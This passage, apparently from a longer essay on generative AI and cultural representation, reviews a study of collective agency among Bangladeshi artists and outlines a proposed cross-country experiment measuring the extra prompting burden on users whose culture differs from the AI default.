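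### Agency that belongs to a community

The studies so far mostly treat agency as something an individual has. *Collective Agency in Art-making* (Safir, Tahsin and colleagues, 2025) argues that a community can have it too, and defines collective agency as the capacity of groups to work together towards shared goals, often against existing power structures.

Over nine months in 2024, researchers held workshops in Bangladesh with 26 art and architecture students, architects and designers, and focus groups with five rickshaw painters. They also interviewed 14 artists who practise henna or alpana, a Bengali tradition of painting designs on floors and streets.

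The researchers found that collective agency depended on three things, which they call resonance, co-creation and recognition. Resonance is the connection between a work and the life around it. Architecture students said AI pictures often lacked resonance because the leaves on the trees looked foreign and the houses didn't feel like home. As a result, the students struggled to feel inspired. A henna artist described creating resonance by hand when she adapts Indian designs, which often include goddesses, for Muslim clients.

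Co-creation means that several people shape the work. One alpana artist described neighbours joining in the painting, with music and refreshments, while volunteers diverted traffic. Recognition comes from people who understand the craft, such as the teacher a rickshaw painter trains under for years. A senior painter said that becoming a good artist takes at least 20 years, and asked whether prizes for pictures made from prompts in a few days meant this dedication was worthless.

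A work-around might fix the leaves in a generator's output, but it can't replace the neighbours or the teacher. An individual could therefore have complete control over that output while the community that developed the style lost influence over how people make, teach and value it.

Safir and colleagues propose tools that would let several artists work on one picture, with one controlling the foreground and another the background, and would record who contributed what. They also want sliders to control how far a system blends styles, and a way for communities to give or refuse consent before traditional work enters a training dataset.

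The study is better evidence of how these artists value their work than of how prompting affects them. Participants needed to know something about generative AI or have an opinion on it, but they didn't need to have used it. In the workshops, they discussed invented stories, including one about an artist who discovers that a platform has trained AI on her pictures without permission. Such stories may have drawn their attention to what artists could lose.

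Collective consent also raises the question of who speaks for the community. In the Persian Gulf project, one artist imagined a shared library of cultural data that everyone could add to and correct, like Wikipedia. Another artist and an art historian preferred restricted-access archives. The historian asked why technology should know Iran "through and through", and suggested the country might keep some secrets.

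Restrictions could protect a community and still limit its members. If a committee controlled the use of traditional carpet designs, it might well refuse to let an artist cover them in protest slogans.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares effort and sense of control between users whose culture matches the default and users whose culture doesn't. The study of Indian and American writers comes closest, but it tested autocomplete and found only weak evidence of unequal editing effort. Interviews in Bangladesh can show that people there struggle, but not how much more they struggle than Americans would with the same tool.

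A fair comparison would have to separate culture from skill and patience. Researchers could ask people in both places for a picture of their own family kitchen and for something with little cultural content, such as a red bicycle against a white wall. They could then calculate

extra burden = (kitchen attempts − bicycle attempts in Bangladesh) − (kitchen attempts − bicycle attempts in the US)

In an invented example, Bangladeshi participants need nine attempts for the kitchen and four for the bicycle, while Americans need five and three. The extra burden on the Bangladeshi participants is then (9 − 4) − (5 − 3) = 3 attempts. The same subtraction would work for time spent, or for participants' answers when asked directly how much they felt they had determined the result. Participants would need to write in the language they normally use, since translation is part of the burden.

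The study would need many more participants than the studies with artists. If the difference between a person's two tasks had a standard deviation of about five attempts, it would take roughly 100 people in each country to have an 80% chance of detecting an extra burden of two attempts.

Participants would also have to judge the images of their own kitchens, because an outsider might accept a cliché. *The Case for ‘Thick Evaluations’ of Cultural Representation in AI* (2025) argues more generally that measurement should reflect communities' experiences. To measure freedom of subject as well, the researchers would need to ask what else people had wanted to make and why they hadn't tried. They would also need to recruit people who no longer use image generators, because a study of current users' prompts would miss the Kenyan participant's birthday posters.
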